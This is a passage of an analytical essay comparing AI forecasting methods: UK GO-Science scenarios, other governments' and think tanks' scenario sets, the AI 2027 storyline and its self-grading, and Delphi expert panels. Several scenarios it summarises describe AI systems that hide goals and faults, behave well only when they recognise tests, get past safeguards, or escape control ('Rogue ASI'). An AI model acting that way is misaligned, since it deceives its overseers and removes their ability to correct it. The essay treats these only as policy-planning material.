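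The largest change is the fall in safety from 4 to 1 between Knife Edge and Take-Off. In Knife Edge, the company's system had passed every agreed check, but evaluators worried that it might behave well only because it recognised the tests, and some researchers feared that it could get past its safeguards. The score of 4 was based on how safe the system appeared. In Take-Off, the same kind of system does have hidden goals, so the scenario scores 1. GO-Science explains that it wanted the score to reflect the scenario's themes more accurately. It also wanted to bring in ideas from Unpredictable Advanced AI, which already scored 1, and to define more clearly the risk of AI pursuing the wrong goals.

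The new score is clearer, but the change removed a useful test. Officials who worked through Knife Edge had to decide what to do about a system that might or might not be dangerous, as a real government probably would. Readers of Take-Off already know whether the system is dangerous. A team using Take-Off can restore the uncertainty by giving participants only the information that people in the story have, such as the leaked memo and the seemingly isolated incidents.

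The old and new capability scores are not on the same scale. In AI Disappoints, AI struggled with multi-step tasks and usually needed close supervision. Slow Burn has the same capability score of 1, yet its AI outperforms experts in software engineering and cybersecurity. The least capable AI that GO-Science considers plausible for 2030 became much more capable in under three years. In 2023 the office listed AI that repeatedly improves itself as a "wildcard", "possible, but not likely" by 2030. By 2026 such improvement drove one of the five main scenarios.

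Take-Off also exposes a weakness in the morphological method, whose coherence check can remove futures that the same office later takes seriously. The scenario combines very unsafe AI (a security score of 1) with heavy use (an adoption score of 4). In 2023, the experts thought that weak safety would lead to low use because people would not trust unsafe systems, and none of the five earlier scenarios combined weak safety with heavy use. In 2026, Take-Off made the combination believable by adding a race between states and a system that conceals its faults.

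### Testing a policy against the scenarios

GO-Science intends the scenarios mainly for policy stress-testing, in which officials test how a policy would perform in each scenario. For each one, they ask which conditions would help or hinder the policy, who would gain or lose, and what they would need to start, stop or change now. They then look for actions that make sense in several scenarios.

Suppose a department plans to retrain laid-off office workers to audit AI systems. In Slow Burn, few people need the scheme and there are few auditing jobs, so it does little harm or good. In Open Frontier, many more people lose their jobs, but there are still a limited number of auditing jobs. The scheme works well in Augmented Growth, where employers create many jobs overseeing AI. It fails in Transformation Economy, where most new work depends on physical presence, manual skill or human contact.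 It also fails in Take-Off, because people approve recommendations they barely understand.

The scheme clearly succeeds in one of the five futures, which officials could not have learned by testing it only against the future they expected. They might broaden it to cover care work and construction, since demand for both holds up in several scenarios. They could also choose a signpost, an observable event that shows which future is arriving. A collapse in recruitment for entry-level office jobs would be a good signpost because it happens in both scenarios where the original scheme fails.

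GO-Science recommends two further exercises. In backcasting, officials choose a future they want and work backwards from 2030 to find the steps that would lead there. In the other, they test plans against shocks, including the failure of trends that most people expect to continue. One of GO-Science's examples is that the big technology companies fall behind the frontier and do not catch up. This exercise helps make up for GO-Science building the same background trends into every scenario in 2023.

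The Department of Health and Social Care provides the most detailed published example of the scenarios in use. It took the arrival of advanced AI for granted, so it fixed capability at a high level and focused on how Britain would deploy, govern and benefit from the technology. It then reinterpreted four of the other factors for health. Access covered the ability to run AI across the health service and the dependence on suppliers that this would create. Security concerned whether rules could manage risk without harming competitiveness. Adoption concerned whether using AI more deeply would build British capability or tie the service to particular platforms. Cooperation covered whether Britain would build or buy its AI, and how much influence it would have over international standards.

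The department chose Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and extended each further into the future to put the system under more strain. For each one, it looked first at the department's strategic questions and then at the effects on the health system, social care, patients, staff and fairness. Finally, it interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics, AI specialists and others about whether the scenarios were credible and what they left out. Analysts coded the anonymised transcripts and used them to revise the scenarios.

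The team was right to ask the same questions of every scenario, because this let it compare the scenarios properly. The choice of scenarios is harder to defend. All three score 4 or 5 for adoption, although the department had said it most wanted to understand deployment. National scores may not apply to hospitals, and the department was more interested in the kind of adoption than the amount. Even so, it left out Slow Burn, in which public opposition discourages the use of AI in health care, and Open Frontier, in which hostile actors frequently disrupt critical infrastructure with AI-enabled cyberattacks. A hospital plan could pass all three tests and still leave the hospital unprepared for either problem.

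GO-Science describes how the department carried out the exercise but not which plans changed afterwards. It also says that departments have used its scenarios widely and regularly ask for them. Neither account shows whether any policy improved as a result.

### Three choices that shape the results

GO-Science excluded new UK government action from both sets of scenarios so that departments could test their own ideas. This makes sense, since nobody can measure the effect of a retraining scheme in a scenario that already includes one. But it makes the scenarios gloomier than the future GO-Science expects. In 2023 the office said it was implausible that the government would do nothing before 2030, and it deliberately included no largely favourable scenario.

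In 2023 GO-Science also had researchers show the scenarios to 32 members of the public, who each attended two workshops. Participants found the risks easier to imagine than the benefits. People may think about AI this way in general, but the scenarios were also designed to describe difficult futures, which may have influenced the responses. GO-Science added the Augmented Growth scenario in 2026 to give a more balanced picture.

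The new scenario, Augmented Growth, was meant to leave out British policy but includes some of it. The countries that agree on safety standards include the members of Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance to which the UK belongs. Patients also benefit from transformed public services, which in Britain would require the government to buy and introduce the technology. An official who wanted to test a proposal for international safety standards would find them already in the scenario. In every scenario, foreign governments act freely by restricting exports, taking over companies or limiting access to models. Because Britain mostly does not act, the scenarios probably make it look more helpless than it is.

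GO-Science treats the likelihood of each scenario as outside the scope of its report. It argues that more data and calculation cannot remove deep uncertainty.

The omission may lead readers to assume that the five scenarios, presented side by side, deserve equal weight. The method doesn't support that assumption. In 2023 the experts voted for scenarios that were diverse and interesting, and they disagreed about how plausible some were. Some thought the Knife Edge future was implausible by 2030, while others thought it plausible enough to plan for.

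GO-Science also makes judgements about likelihood elsewhere in the 2026 report. It expects a few large companies to keep dominating the frontier, so it must consider Open Frontier, where many companies and countries compete, less likely than at least some of the alternatives. It also describes one of its three trajectories as the continuation of current trends, which many readers will take as the default. Stating these judgements next to the scenarios they affect would help departments with limited time.

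GO-Science generally assumes that people will use AI more as it becomes more capable and reliable, and it lists this assumption among the limitations of its work. As a result, both scenarios with slowed progress have adoption scores of 3 or below, the other three score 4 or 5, and no scenario has very capable AI that few people use.

GO-Science's scenarios leave out a future in which AI is powerful but few workplaces use it, though the office's own evidence gives reasons to take that future seriously. In 2026 only about one firm in four used AI, and in those firms fewer than a third of employees did. GO-Science also cites a study in which 90 per cent of people preferred advice they believed came from a human expert, even when the AI's advice had been rated better. Laws, unclear liability and restricted access could also keep powerful AI out of ordinary workplaces for years.

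The 2023 scenario Unpredictable Advanced AI scored 5 for capability but only 2 for use. GO-Science lost this combination when it merged the scenario into Take-Off. A department can restore it by combining the capability of Augmented Growth with the adoption of Slow Burn. A hospital programme that relies on AI to save staff time would fail in a future where AI is capable but little used, though it could succeed in all three scenarios that the health department used.

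## Scenario sets from other governments and institutes, and single detailed storylines

GO-Science kept a scenario only if experts found it plausible that its parts could occur together. Other teams that wrote AI scenarios in 2025 and 2026 chose them by different rules, which explain much of the difference in their advice. One group of forecasters instead published a single story with many dates and numbers, and invited readers to check it later.

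### Four sets and how their writers chose them

In February 2026 Policy Horizons Canada published the four scenarios it had built from its twenty insights. It tells them partly through comics, mock documents and short stories, some dated 2035. In one comic, a woman with good credit applies for 22 flats and gets an instant rejection each time. Her landlord's software has recorded her brother, who looks after her son when she works nights, as an unknown man. It has also treated a ball and a doll on the patio as signs of an undeclared tenant. Other landlords can see these results and turn her down, and she never learns why.

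A housing official can take questions from this comic, such as who must tell the applicant and who is liable for the mistake. The first three scenarios all describe a society full of AI. In one, people lose their privacy; in another, they let AI agents run their social lives; and in a third, they suffer from unreliable systems that nobody is accountable for. None of the three helps an official consider what would happen if AI became far more capable or stopped improving. Policy Horizons Canada deliberately gives no policy guidance.

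The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, started from the most extreme possibilities. On 26 March 2025 it held a one-day workshop in Ottawa with the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. The participants were about 30 people, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2026) describes scenarios that the organisers had largely written in advance in a background paper.

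The organisers used three variables: AI's path to 2030, whether people could reliably control the systems, and whether the frontier had many developers, two, or one. The five possible paths ranged from a stall to superintelligence, which means AI that vastly exceeds people at most or all cognitive tasks. Of the 30 combinations, the organisers picked five because they highlighted neglected dangers to national security. In "AI Stall", capabilities barely improve but people use AI far more. In "Precarious Precipice", AI falls just short of AGI. The other three scenarios feature superintelligence. In "Hypercompetition", two or more companies or states each control a superintelligence. In "Hyperpower", a single actor controls the only one. In "Rogue ASI", nobody can control it.

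Cass-Beggs and da Mota think it highly unlikely that people could control a superintelligence built by 2030. They still kept two scenarios in which people control one, because some companies and policymakers are counting on that outcome. A coherence check like GO-Science's might have removed both. Keeping them was sensible, since officials need to examine an assumption that powerful people are acting on, even if the planners doubt it.

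The organisers also treated "progress has levelled off" and "progress continues fast" as nearly the same scenario, because people living in 2030 could not be sure that a pause would last. Officials using Precarious Precipice therefore face the kind of doubt that GO-Science removed when it turned Knife Edge into Take-Off. In the scenario, AI agents in 2030 complete coding tasks that take an expert several hours or days, but METR's 12-hour figure for the best models of February 2026 already falls within that range.

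The main advice is to prepare now for AGI or superintelligence within five years. Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that even a 5 per cent chance would make it irresponsible to have no plan. They divide possible measures into "no regrets" actions, which help in most or all of the scenarios, and "necessary bets", which address the dangers of a single scenario. Hardening computer systems against attack is a no-regrets action. The necessary bets include an international ability to stop anyone from creating superintelligence until there is enough evidence that people can control it. Cass-Beggs and da Mota want governments to start on both kinds of measure, instead of keeping the necessary bets in reserve as is usual, in case AI improves too suddenly for governments to catch up.

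They call the cost relatively modest but do not estimate it, and some of the bets conflict. Preparing for AI Stall would require rapid adoption with fewer regulatory barriers, while preparing for Precarious Precipice may require international limits on how much work and decision-making societies automate. The advice also follows partly from how the organisers chose the scenarios, because picking them for being extreme and neglected made it almost certain that they would conclude governments are neglecting extreme scenarios.

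In the discussions, one group considered a future in which the United States held the only superintelligence, and its members argued at length over the benefits. Another group, considering the same future with China in control, named no benefits, and some of its members called it the worst thing that could happen. Since the main difference was the country, the contrast shows how much the participants' judgement depended on whom they trusted. The background paper's neutral label, "single controllable ASI", had hidden this.

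The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, used a method closer to GO-Science's. Between August 2024 and April 2025, its team listed 25 factors and cut them to nine by dropping those that were mainly causes or consequences of the others. It dropped job losses, for example, because they depend largely on how independently AI can work. It turned each remaining factor into a yes-or-no question with a definition. "Automated AI R&D" meant that AI agents could make the whole process of AI research at least three times faster.

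Nine yes-or-no questions have 512 possible combinations of answers. The team struck out pairs and triplets of answers that it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and published four rules for doing so. One rule excludes an all-out race between the American and Chinese governments unless AI can speed up AI research. Together, the four rules leave 210 combinations. The team therefore relied on its judgement of which differences mattered to policymakers to get from there to about ten stories.

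Another rule removes futures in which powerful open-weight models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale. CFG left these futures out because misuse is more relevant to policy and it wanted a manageable number of scenarios, not because it thought them unlikely. As a result, every scenario in the set with powerful open-weight models includes large-scale misuse, which a reader could easily mistake for a finding.

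Twenty outside experts from academia, civil society and government reviewed the drafts, and CFG excluded anyone with a direct industry affiliation. The team had assumed that a state-backed arms race would end in open conflict, but reviewers suggested a long stand-off instead, so CFG kept both endings.

CFG's *The future of AI* presents five scenarios (Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off) with two endings each. The scenarios differ in whether automated research makes AI improve rapidly or progress levels off, and in whether one actor dominates development or several compete. The stories run year by year, one of them to 2032. In Plateau, a leading company gambles in 2027 on one enormous training run. In one ending, the run disappoints, investors leave, and people gradually learn to use the modest AI they have. In the other, it succeeds, a rival releases a similar model openly,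 a research group breaks its safeguards, and criminals use it to attack small firms and local governments.

CFG advises governments to build resilience in cybersecurity, the economy and public institutions, and to develop safeguards that still work as AI improves. Although it chose not to assign likelihoods to the scenarios, one of its five main conclusions is a qualitative forecast that futures without disruption are unlikely.

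The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (2026) has the simplest design. Its four scenarios differ only in whether AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The paper draws on expert views and evidence on recent trends, and finds all four plausible. It presents them as a baseline for later analysis. The OECD says the paper contributed to the International AI Safety Report 2026.

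| Set | Who took part | How the writers chose the futures | Horizon | AI beyond human level | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy Horizons Canada | Government analysts and AI experts | Combined 20 insights into four stories | About 2035 | Absent from the first three | None, by design |
| Cass-Beggs and da Mota | About 30 officials, researchers and industry representatives | Picked 5 of 30 combinations for neglected security risks | 2030 | Central to three of five | Prepare now for superintelligence, with international cooperation |
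| CFG | Own team and 20 outside reviewers | Cut 512 combinations by rules and judgement | Up to 2032 | Present in Take-off | Build resilience and stronger safeguards |
| OECD | Experts | Divided the pace of progress into four classes | 2030 | Depends on the class | Use as a baseline |

Agreement among these sets is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of the same people worked on them. People who meet and read one another's drafts tend to notice and overlook the same uncertainties. Cass-Beggs and da Mota both reviewed CFG's drafts, as did Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two of the forecasters who wrote the single story. CFG also credits individual contributions from Hamish Hobbs and Dexter Docherty, who co-wrote the OECD paper.

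### AI 2027, a single dated story

On 3 April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story about the arrival of superhuman AI. The group's founder, Kokotajlo, had written a shorter story in 2021 about the years to 2026. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the 2021 story later read like a slightly garbled but basically reasonable history. OpenAI hired Kokotajlo a year after that story appeared, and he left in 2024 after a public dispute. In a podcast interview, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (Filan, 2026), Lifland said the team wrote the new scenario because it knew of no good one that tried to follow events all the way through.

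Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027* with the stated goal of predictive accuracy. They wrote it one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again. The story follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, which leads its rivals by three to nine months and trains AI mainly to speed up AI research. By the end of 2025 the company is building data centres for a model that will need 200 times the computing power used to train GPT-4. During 2027 its systems go from automating all coding to superintelligence.

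The team first wrote an ending in which a race turns out badly. It then added a second branch, a slowdown, to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point. More than 100 people commented on drafts, and the team ran about 25 tabletop exercises. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more readable.

Separate forecasts support the story. A computing forecast projects that the leading company's training runs will grow about 3.4-fold a year. A timelines model estimates when AI will match the best human programmers. The story follows one of the model's central paths, which reaches that point in March 2027. Readers can compare that path with METR's measurements of task length. A takeoff forecast estimates how fast such AI would improve its successors.

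The year in the title was the team's modal forecast, the single most likely year, and its members' median forecasts were somewhat later. If a forecaster gives an event a 20 per cent chance in 2027, 15 per cent in 2028 and smaller chances in each later year, 2027 is the most likely year, but there is about an 80 per cent chance that the event comes later or never. A story has to be set in some year, and the modal one is a reasonable choice, but the title does not show how uncertain the forecast was.

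News coverage then treated the year as a firm prediction. When the team lengthened its forecasts, eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* described the team as "backpedaling" and said it had thought fully autonomous coding likely by 2027. In November 2025 the team added a note to its website explaining the difference between the modal year and the medians. Part of the change was real, however. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which replaced the original models, puts full coding automation about three to five years later than those models did, largely because its builders had become less optimistic about how much AI speeds up research before that point.

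The story also reached officials through other scenario writers. It appeared a week after the Ottawa workshop, but the workshop's report for Canadian policymakers lists it among AI scenario studies. CFG, which writes for European policymakers, used the story's computing forecast as the usual upper limit in its own scenarios.

### How the authors graded it

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened. For each measure, they estimated the pace of real progress relative to the scenario, with 1 meaning on schedule. They concluded that progress was running at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace.

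| Measure | In the story | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software problems, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 (OpenAI) |
| Lead over the nearest rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

One of the clearest misses was on the coding test, where scores started at 72 per cent and rose by about a fifth of the predicted gain. Revenue grew slightly faster than predicted. Computing power grew mostly on schedule, except perhaps for the largest single training run. The graders' best guess was that no company had done a run substantially larger than the one behind GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from February 2025, though they were very unsure. CFG had assumed that the largest run would grow in every scenario, at a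 rate starting at 2.5-fold a year even in Plateau. If the guess is right, both projects made the same mistake, which is a danger when scenario writers borrow one another's numbers.

The AI Futures Project averaged its results by category because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which would otherwise have dominated the overall grade. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84 per cent. Averaging by category is defensible, because computing power is only an indirect sign of what AI can do. Still, the project was grading its own predictions, and its choice of method moved the grade by ten points or more. It published every prediction and result in a spreadsheet, so anyone can recalculate the grade.

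At 65 per cent of the pace, the story's events of 2027 would stretch from late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly, so they moved their estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. In July 2026 they added that newer data suggested a pace of about 75 per cent. By the simple calculation, the sequence would then run from around August 2027 to late 2028.

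A pace figure measures only whether events are early or late, and assumes that they are following the right path. Comparing company leads helps check that assumption, because in reality the top American companies were almost level. A company with a year's lead could pause to make its systems safer, as CFG notes, whereas one with a two-month lead would lose it almost at once if it did. The story's hopeful ending could therefore be harder to reach than the 65 per cent figure suggests, even if AI develops on time.

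The forecasts have since moved closer to the original date. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported in April that Kokotajlo's median for the automation of coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, because AI had improved at long coding tasks faster than expected. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, used a METR estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up due to AI. They calculated that this put AI's contribution five months ahead of the story. They all now expect AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down.

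The two results measure different things. The February grade combined test scores, money and computing power for 2025, while the November figure concerns how much AI speeds up research at one company. METR's estimate is also wide, since its researchers would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to three times the historical rate. The authors admit that their own model did badly. Less than three months earlier, its most aggressive version had put the chance of an acceleration this large below 4 per cent.

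Tadepalli had largely confirmed METR's findings, but in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) objects to the storyline's inferences from them. Evidence that AI speeds up AI research does not show that the resulting systems would soon match experts in every other field. Matching them may require data that developers can only collect slowly in the outside world. Tadepalli also suspects that extra computing power for experiments explains some of the acceleration. The first objection is stronger, because the storyline's later chapters depend on a quick step from better AI research to superintelligence.

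### What each design gives up

Readers can check Kokotajlo and colleagues' forecast of 85 per cent by mid-2025. They can't test the OECD's four classes of scenario in the same way, because at least one of them will fit almost any pace of progress. GO-Science says the future may mix elements of all its scenarios, which makes them even harder to test. A set like this can still fail its users if it leaves out what actually happens.

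Working out one storyline in detail makes writers ask how a company's lead, a government's reaction and a technical result would affect one another. Kokotajlo and colleagues say this helped them notice questions they had not considered. But each added detail makes the storyline less likely to come true, and a ministry that prepares only for OpenBrain's path may have nothing ready for a plateau in AI progress or a wave of misuse by small groups. A set of scenarios can instead overwhelm readers. CFG limited itself to about ten stories for this reason, though even ten is a lot for a minister with little time.

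Writers can reduce both problems by putting dates in their scenarios. CFG did this, so readers can rule out its scenarios one at a time. In its Plateau scenario, progress has levelled off further by late 2026, and defence analysts no longer expect AI to bring a decisive military advantage. METR's estimate that one leading company is advancing at about twice its usual speed contradicts the levelling off. Progress could still stall later, but a government that used CFG's set in 2025 now has a reason to shift its attention from Plateau to the faster scenarios.

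Writers can also use a detailed story to argue for a policy. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, July 2026) describes how the American and Chinese governments could delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Kokotajlo and colleagues present this storyline as a recommendation, not a prediction, so events cannot prove it wrong as they can *AI 2027*. Critics can instead ask whether each step is feasible and whether either government would have a reason to take it.

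## Delphi panels: expert agreement through repeated anonymous rounds

Members of a Delphi panel give their views separately and anonymously, so rank and confidence count for less than in a group discussion. GO-Science, by contrast, gathered much of its expert opinion in workshops, and the participants in Ottawa debated their scenarios in a single day. CFG borrowed part of the Delphi method to collect outside feedback on its scenarios, and called its approach Delphi-inspired.

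### How a panel works

The organiser, usually called the facilitator, decides who counts as an expert and sends every member the same questions. Members answer alone and, in a well-run panel, explain their answers. For a numerical question, the facilitator then calculates the median (the middle answer when all are ranked) and the interquartile range (the span of the middle half of the answers). Members receive these figures and the anonymised written reasons, and may change their answers.

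The facilitator repeats this until the answers stop moving much or the panel has completed a set number of rounds. Two or three rounds are typical, because members drop out over time. The median from the final round normally becomes the panel's answer, with every member counting equally. Some facilitators stop when the answers agree, but it is better to stop when they are stable, because a panel that has settled into two firm camps is finished even though its members disagree.

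Panel members never meet, so they learn one another's views only through the facilitator. OTexts' *The Delphi method*, a chapter of an online forecasting textbook, warns that the facilitator's skill can greatly affect the chance of success.

Suppose a facilitator asks seven experts what year an AI system will first run a small company for twelve months without human help. The answers below are invented.

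| Expert | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2028 | 2033 |
| B | 2030 | 2036 |
| C | 2034 | 2037 |
| D | 2038 | 2038 |
| E | 2040 | 2039 |
| F | 2045 | 2040 |
| G | 2055 | 2042 |
| **Median** | 2038 | 2038 |
| **Interquartile range** | 2030–2045 | 2036–2040 |

The interquartile range shrinks from fifteen years to four, and a facilitator looking for agreement would stop here. If the event happens in 2030, the median is eight years too late in both rounds. The first-round range just included 2030, but every second-round answer is too late, including the one from Expert B, who had first answered 2030.

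The members' average individual error fell slightly, from about nine years to about eight, because F and G moved their estimates, which had been far too late, much earlier. An organiser could truthfully report that the second round improved the experts' estimates, even though the group's answer was no more accurate and looked much more certain.

### What panels on advanced AI have asked

RAND's 1964 panels gave years and probabilities, which anyone can now check against events. The best-known recent panels on AI mostly rank policies, risks or research topics. Nobody can check those rankings, because no event will show whether a policy deserved nine points out of ten.

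*Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) describes a Delphi panel on what researchers who forecast AI should work on. Of the 32 specialists invited, 15 took part. In the first round, they answered four open questions. The facilitators merged the replies into lists and sent them back for comment, and 12 members then rated each item's importance and feasibility on a scale from 1 to 5. Members rated the items only once, so nobody revised a score after seeing the others' scores.

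Members rated how to validate forecasts of AI progress as the most important question, with a mean of 4.62. Among methods, they preferred combinations of statistics and judgement (4.52), followed by Delphi panels (3.69), scenario analysis (3.59), forecasting tournaments (2.99) and role-play games (2.91). Only six to nine people rated each method, and their answers varied by about a point either way, so the scores are not a reliable ranking. The gap between Delphi panels and tournaments could easily be due to chance.

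The Millennium Project, a futures research network with branches around the world, asked a much larger group how to govern AGI. It defined AGI as a general-purpose AI that can learn, edit its own code and tackle new problems on its own, about as well as people or better. Its *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) describes a "Real-Time Delphi", which has no separate rounds. The questionnaire stayed open from 15 November to 31 December 2023, and participants could return as often as they liked to read comments and edit their own. In total, 338 people from 65 countries signed in, but only 229 answered any questions. The Millennium Project's later summary, *Future AI* (2026), gives the panel size as 335, close to the number who signed in.

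Participants rated 41 possible requirements. Seventy per cent gave a 9 or 10 to being able to switch off an AGI, both manually and automatically, if it breaks its operating rules. Only 29 per cent rated real-time auditing of every AGI through embedded software that highly. The executive summary still includes embedded auditing in its list for developers without mentioning the low rating, so a minister who read only the summary would not know which proposals had strong support.

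The panel also judged five models of global governance. Between 41 and 51 per cent of its members thought each model would be highly or very highly effective. An AGI that nobody owns and that emerges from many independent developers came third, with 45 per cent. A treaty that would put the most powerful AI chips in a few internationally supervised centres came fourth, with 42 per cent. Because these two proposals differ on whether to centralise control of AI, the panel probably contained at least two camps, and an average across all its members would not represent the views of either.

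Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland recruited 272 experts in 37 countries for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) and ran one round a month from September to November 2025. The experts considered 24 risks, such as fraud, unemployment and AI that pursues its own goals. For each risk they knew about, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm to show how likely each level was over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy.

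The panel estimated that 18 of the 24 risks each had at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if organisations and governments took no new measures against AI risks. The highest estimate was 21.5 per cent, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. With pragmatic, cost-effective efforts, that estimate fell to 12 per cent, and five risks remained above 10 per cent. The experts thought users and the public were the most vulnerable, and gave most of the responsibility to governance bodies and the developers of general-purpose models.

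Analysts could score these probabilities after their September 2030 deadline, but it will be difficult. Each figure depends on a condition, and actual policy will probably match neither "no new measures" nor the "pragmatic" measures each expert imagined. The scale also has a gap, because a $50 billion loss is too large for "severe" and too small for "catastrophic". Clear cases, such as a million deaths from one cause, are easy to check, but the panel's figures combine them with much vaguer ones.

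The averages also hide disagreement among the experts. If a quarter of a panel put the chance of a catastrophe at 70 per cent and the rest put it at 5 per cent, the mean would be about 21 per cent, which nobody on the panel believed. Saeri and colleagues report that their experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe, and they caution that the averages summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. Yet they argue that many risk frameworks would treat a 10 per cent chance as intolerable, citing American guidelines on dam safety. Engineers can draw on records of past dam failures, but there is no such record for AI catastrophes, so the comparison makes the panel's estimates seem better supported than they are.

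For vulnerability and responsibility, Saeri and colleagues counted a rating as consensus if at least 90 per cent of answers lay within one point of the median and more than 60 per cent matched it exactly. (The supplement gives the second figure as 50 per cent.) Ratings of "extremely vulnerable" met the rule 81 per cent of the time, but ratings of "moderately vulnerable" met it only 14 per cent of the time. Part of this difference may come from the rule itself. If the median is 5 on a five-point scale, at least half the panel must have chosen 5, whereas the median can be 3 even if few panellists chose 3.

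| Panel | People who answered | Rounds | What they judged | Can analysts score it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | 15, then 12 | Two | Research questions and methods | No |
| The Millennium Project | 229 | Open for over six weeks | 41 requirements and five governance models | No |
| Saeri and colleagues | 272, of whom 214 finished | Three | 24 risks, who is exposed and who is responsible | Only the probabilities, and only roughly |

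### How accurate Delphi panels are

Experimenters usually test the method on questions whose answers they already know or will soon learn. Rowe and Wright's *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999) reviewed these experiments. Delphi groups beat a simple statistical combination of individual estimates in twelve studies, lost in two and tied in two. They beat ordinary discussion groups in five studies, lost in one and tied in two. The review found no consistent evidence that they did better than other structured ways of consulting a group. These counts do not measure the size of the advantage.

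Graefe and Armstrong (2010), in *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*, compared the four methods in a laboratory. They randomly assigned 227 students to 44 groups, eleven for each method. Every group answered ten factual questions, such as what percentage of Americans were 65 or over in 2000, given that the figure in 1900 was 4.1 percent. In the nominal groups, students wrote estimates alone, discussed them face to face and then wrote final estimates alone. In the prediction markets, they traded contracts that paid out according to the right answer, and the final price served as the group's estimate. The Delphi groups gave estimates in two rounds, with comments.

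| Method | Average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Delphi | 5.62 |
| Nominal group | 5.92 |
| Prediction market | 7.07 |
| Face-to-face meeting | 7.21 |

Delphi was the most accurate of the four methods, but the differences between them were not statistically significant. It was clearly better than meetings on two of the ten questions and never clearly worse. It was also the only method that did significantly better overall than a simple average of its members' initial estimates, though the gain was modest. An organiser with little time could get most of the benefit by asking people separately and averaging their answers.

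Testing Delphi on students may not have been fair, because they mostly drew on the same general knowledge and had no bosses to defer to. Graefe and Armstrong expected structured methods to help more when members know different things and when rank matters. By that reasoning, a panel on AI would gain most from mixing people with different inside knowledge, such as chip engineers, laboratory staff and labour economists. Of the experts in the 2025 panel who named their type of employer, only nine worked at frontier AI companies.

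Two studies come closer to real forecasting. In *An examination of group process in judgmental forecasting* (1989), existing work groups made four sales forecasts using Delphi and three other techniques. All four techniques beat the average of the members' first forecasts, which were biased. The thesis *Prediction Markets versus Alternative Methods* reports a field experiment in which prediction markets did as well as Delphi on long-term problems. That result helps someone choosing between the two methods, but it doesn't show that either was accurate.

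None of these experiments tested anything like the arrival of AGI. Green, Armstrong and Graefe (2007) recommended Delphi over ordinary meetings for nearly any problem, except those too complex or too poorly understood for it. Experts disagree about whether the timing of AGI is one of these exceptions.

### Who answers and who gives way

The choice of members can largely determine a panel's result. The Millennium Project recruited through its own branches and contacts, which favours people who already think AGI needs global governance. Saeri and colleagues sent traceable invitations to 826 people, of whom 163 completed the survey, and others volunteered through a public form. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their peers, and that members rated only their own specialities, where they may be most alarmed. The specialists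 who rated the severity of unsafe reliance on AI put it twentieth, but all 272 members ranked it eighth when they could choose their top three concerns from the full list.

Dropout can make a panel's answers converge or shift even if no expert changes their mind. If experts A and G had left the invented panel after the first round, its interquartile range would have narrowed from fifteen years to about ten. If A and B had left, the median would have moved from 2038 to 2040. In the 2025 panel, 58 of the 272 experts did not finish. Organisers can check for this by comparing the rounds using only the experts who completed every round.

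Anonymity removes less pressure to conform than the Delphi method's inventors hoped. In *Improving the Delphi process*, Bolger and Wright reviewed research in social psychology and found that panel members still feel pushed towards the majority. Members may take another's confidence as a sign of status even when it is a poor guide to expertise, and a visible consensus strongly influences their final judgments. In *Group-based judgmental forecasting*, Wright and Rowe conclude that changing one's mind after a group exercise is most likely to be justified when the group is varied and the process protects minority opinion.

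Some design choices reduce the pressure to conform. Saeri and colleagues filled in each member's earlier answers in later rounds, mainly to save time, so changing an answer took more effort than keeping it. They also showed members the full spread of answers, which lets someone with an unusual view see whether anyone shares it. When a facilitator sends back only a median and a range, that person's view looks like an error.

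In Delphi panels on AI, the experts who give way to the group may be those who expect the fastest change. Before the third round of the 2025 panel, members who had rated the risk of AI pursuing its own goals received an AI-written summary of one another's comments. Among the views of "concerned" experts, it listed a prediction that by 2030 the best models could complete engineering tasks of 40 to 80 hours unaided. That prediction sounded alarming to the panel in late 2025, but it now looks cautious, because METR's 12-hour figure for February 2026 would reach that range during 2027 if it kept doubling every seven months.

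### The case for the written reasons

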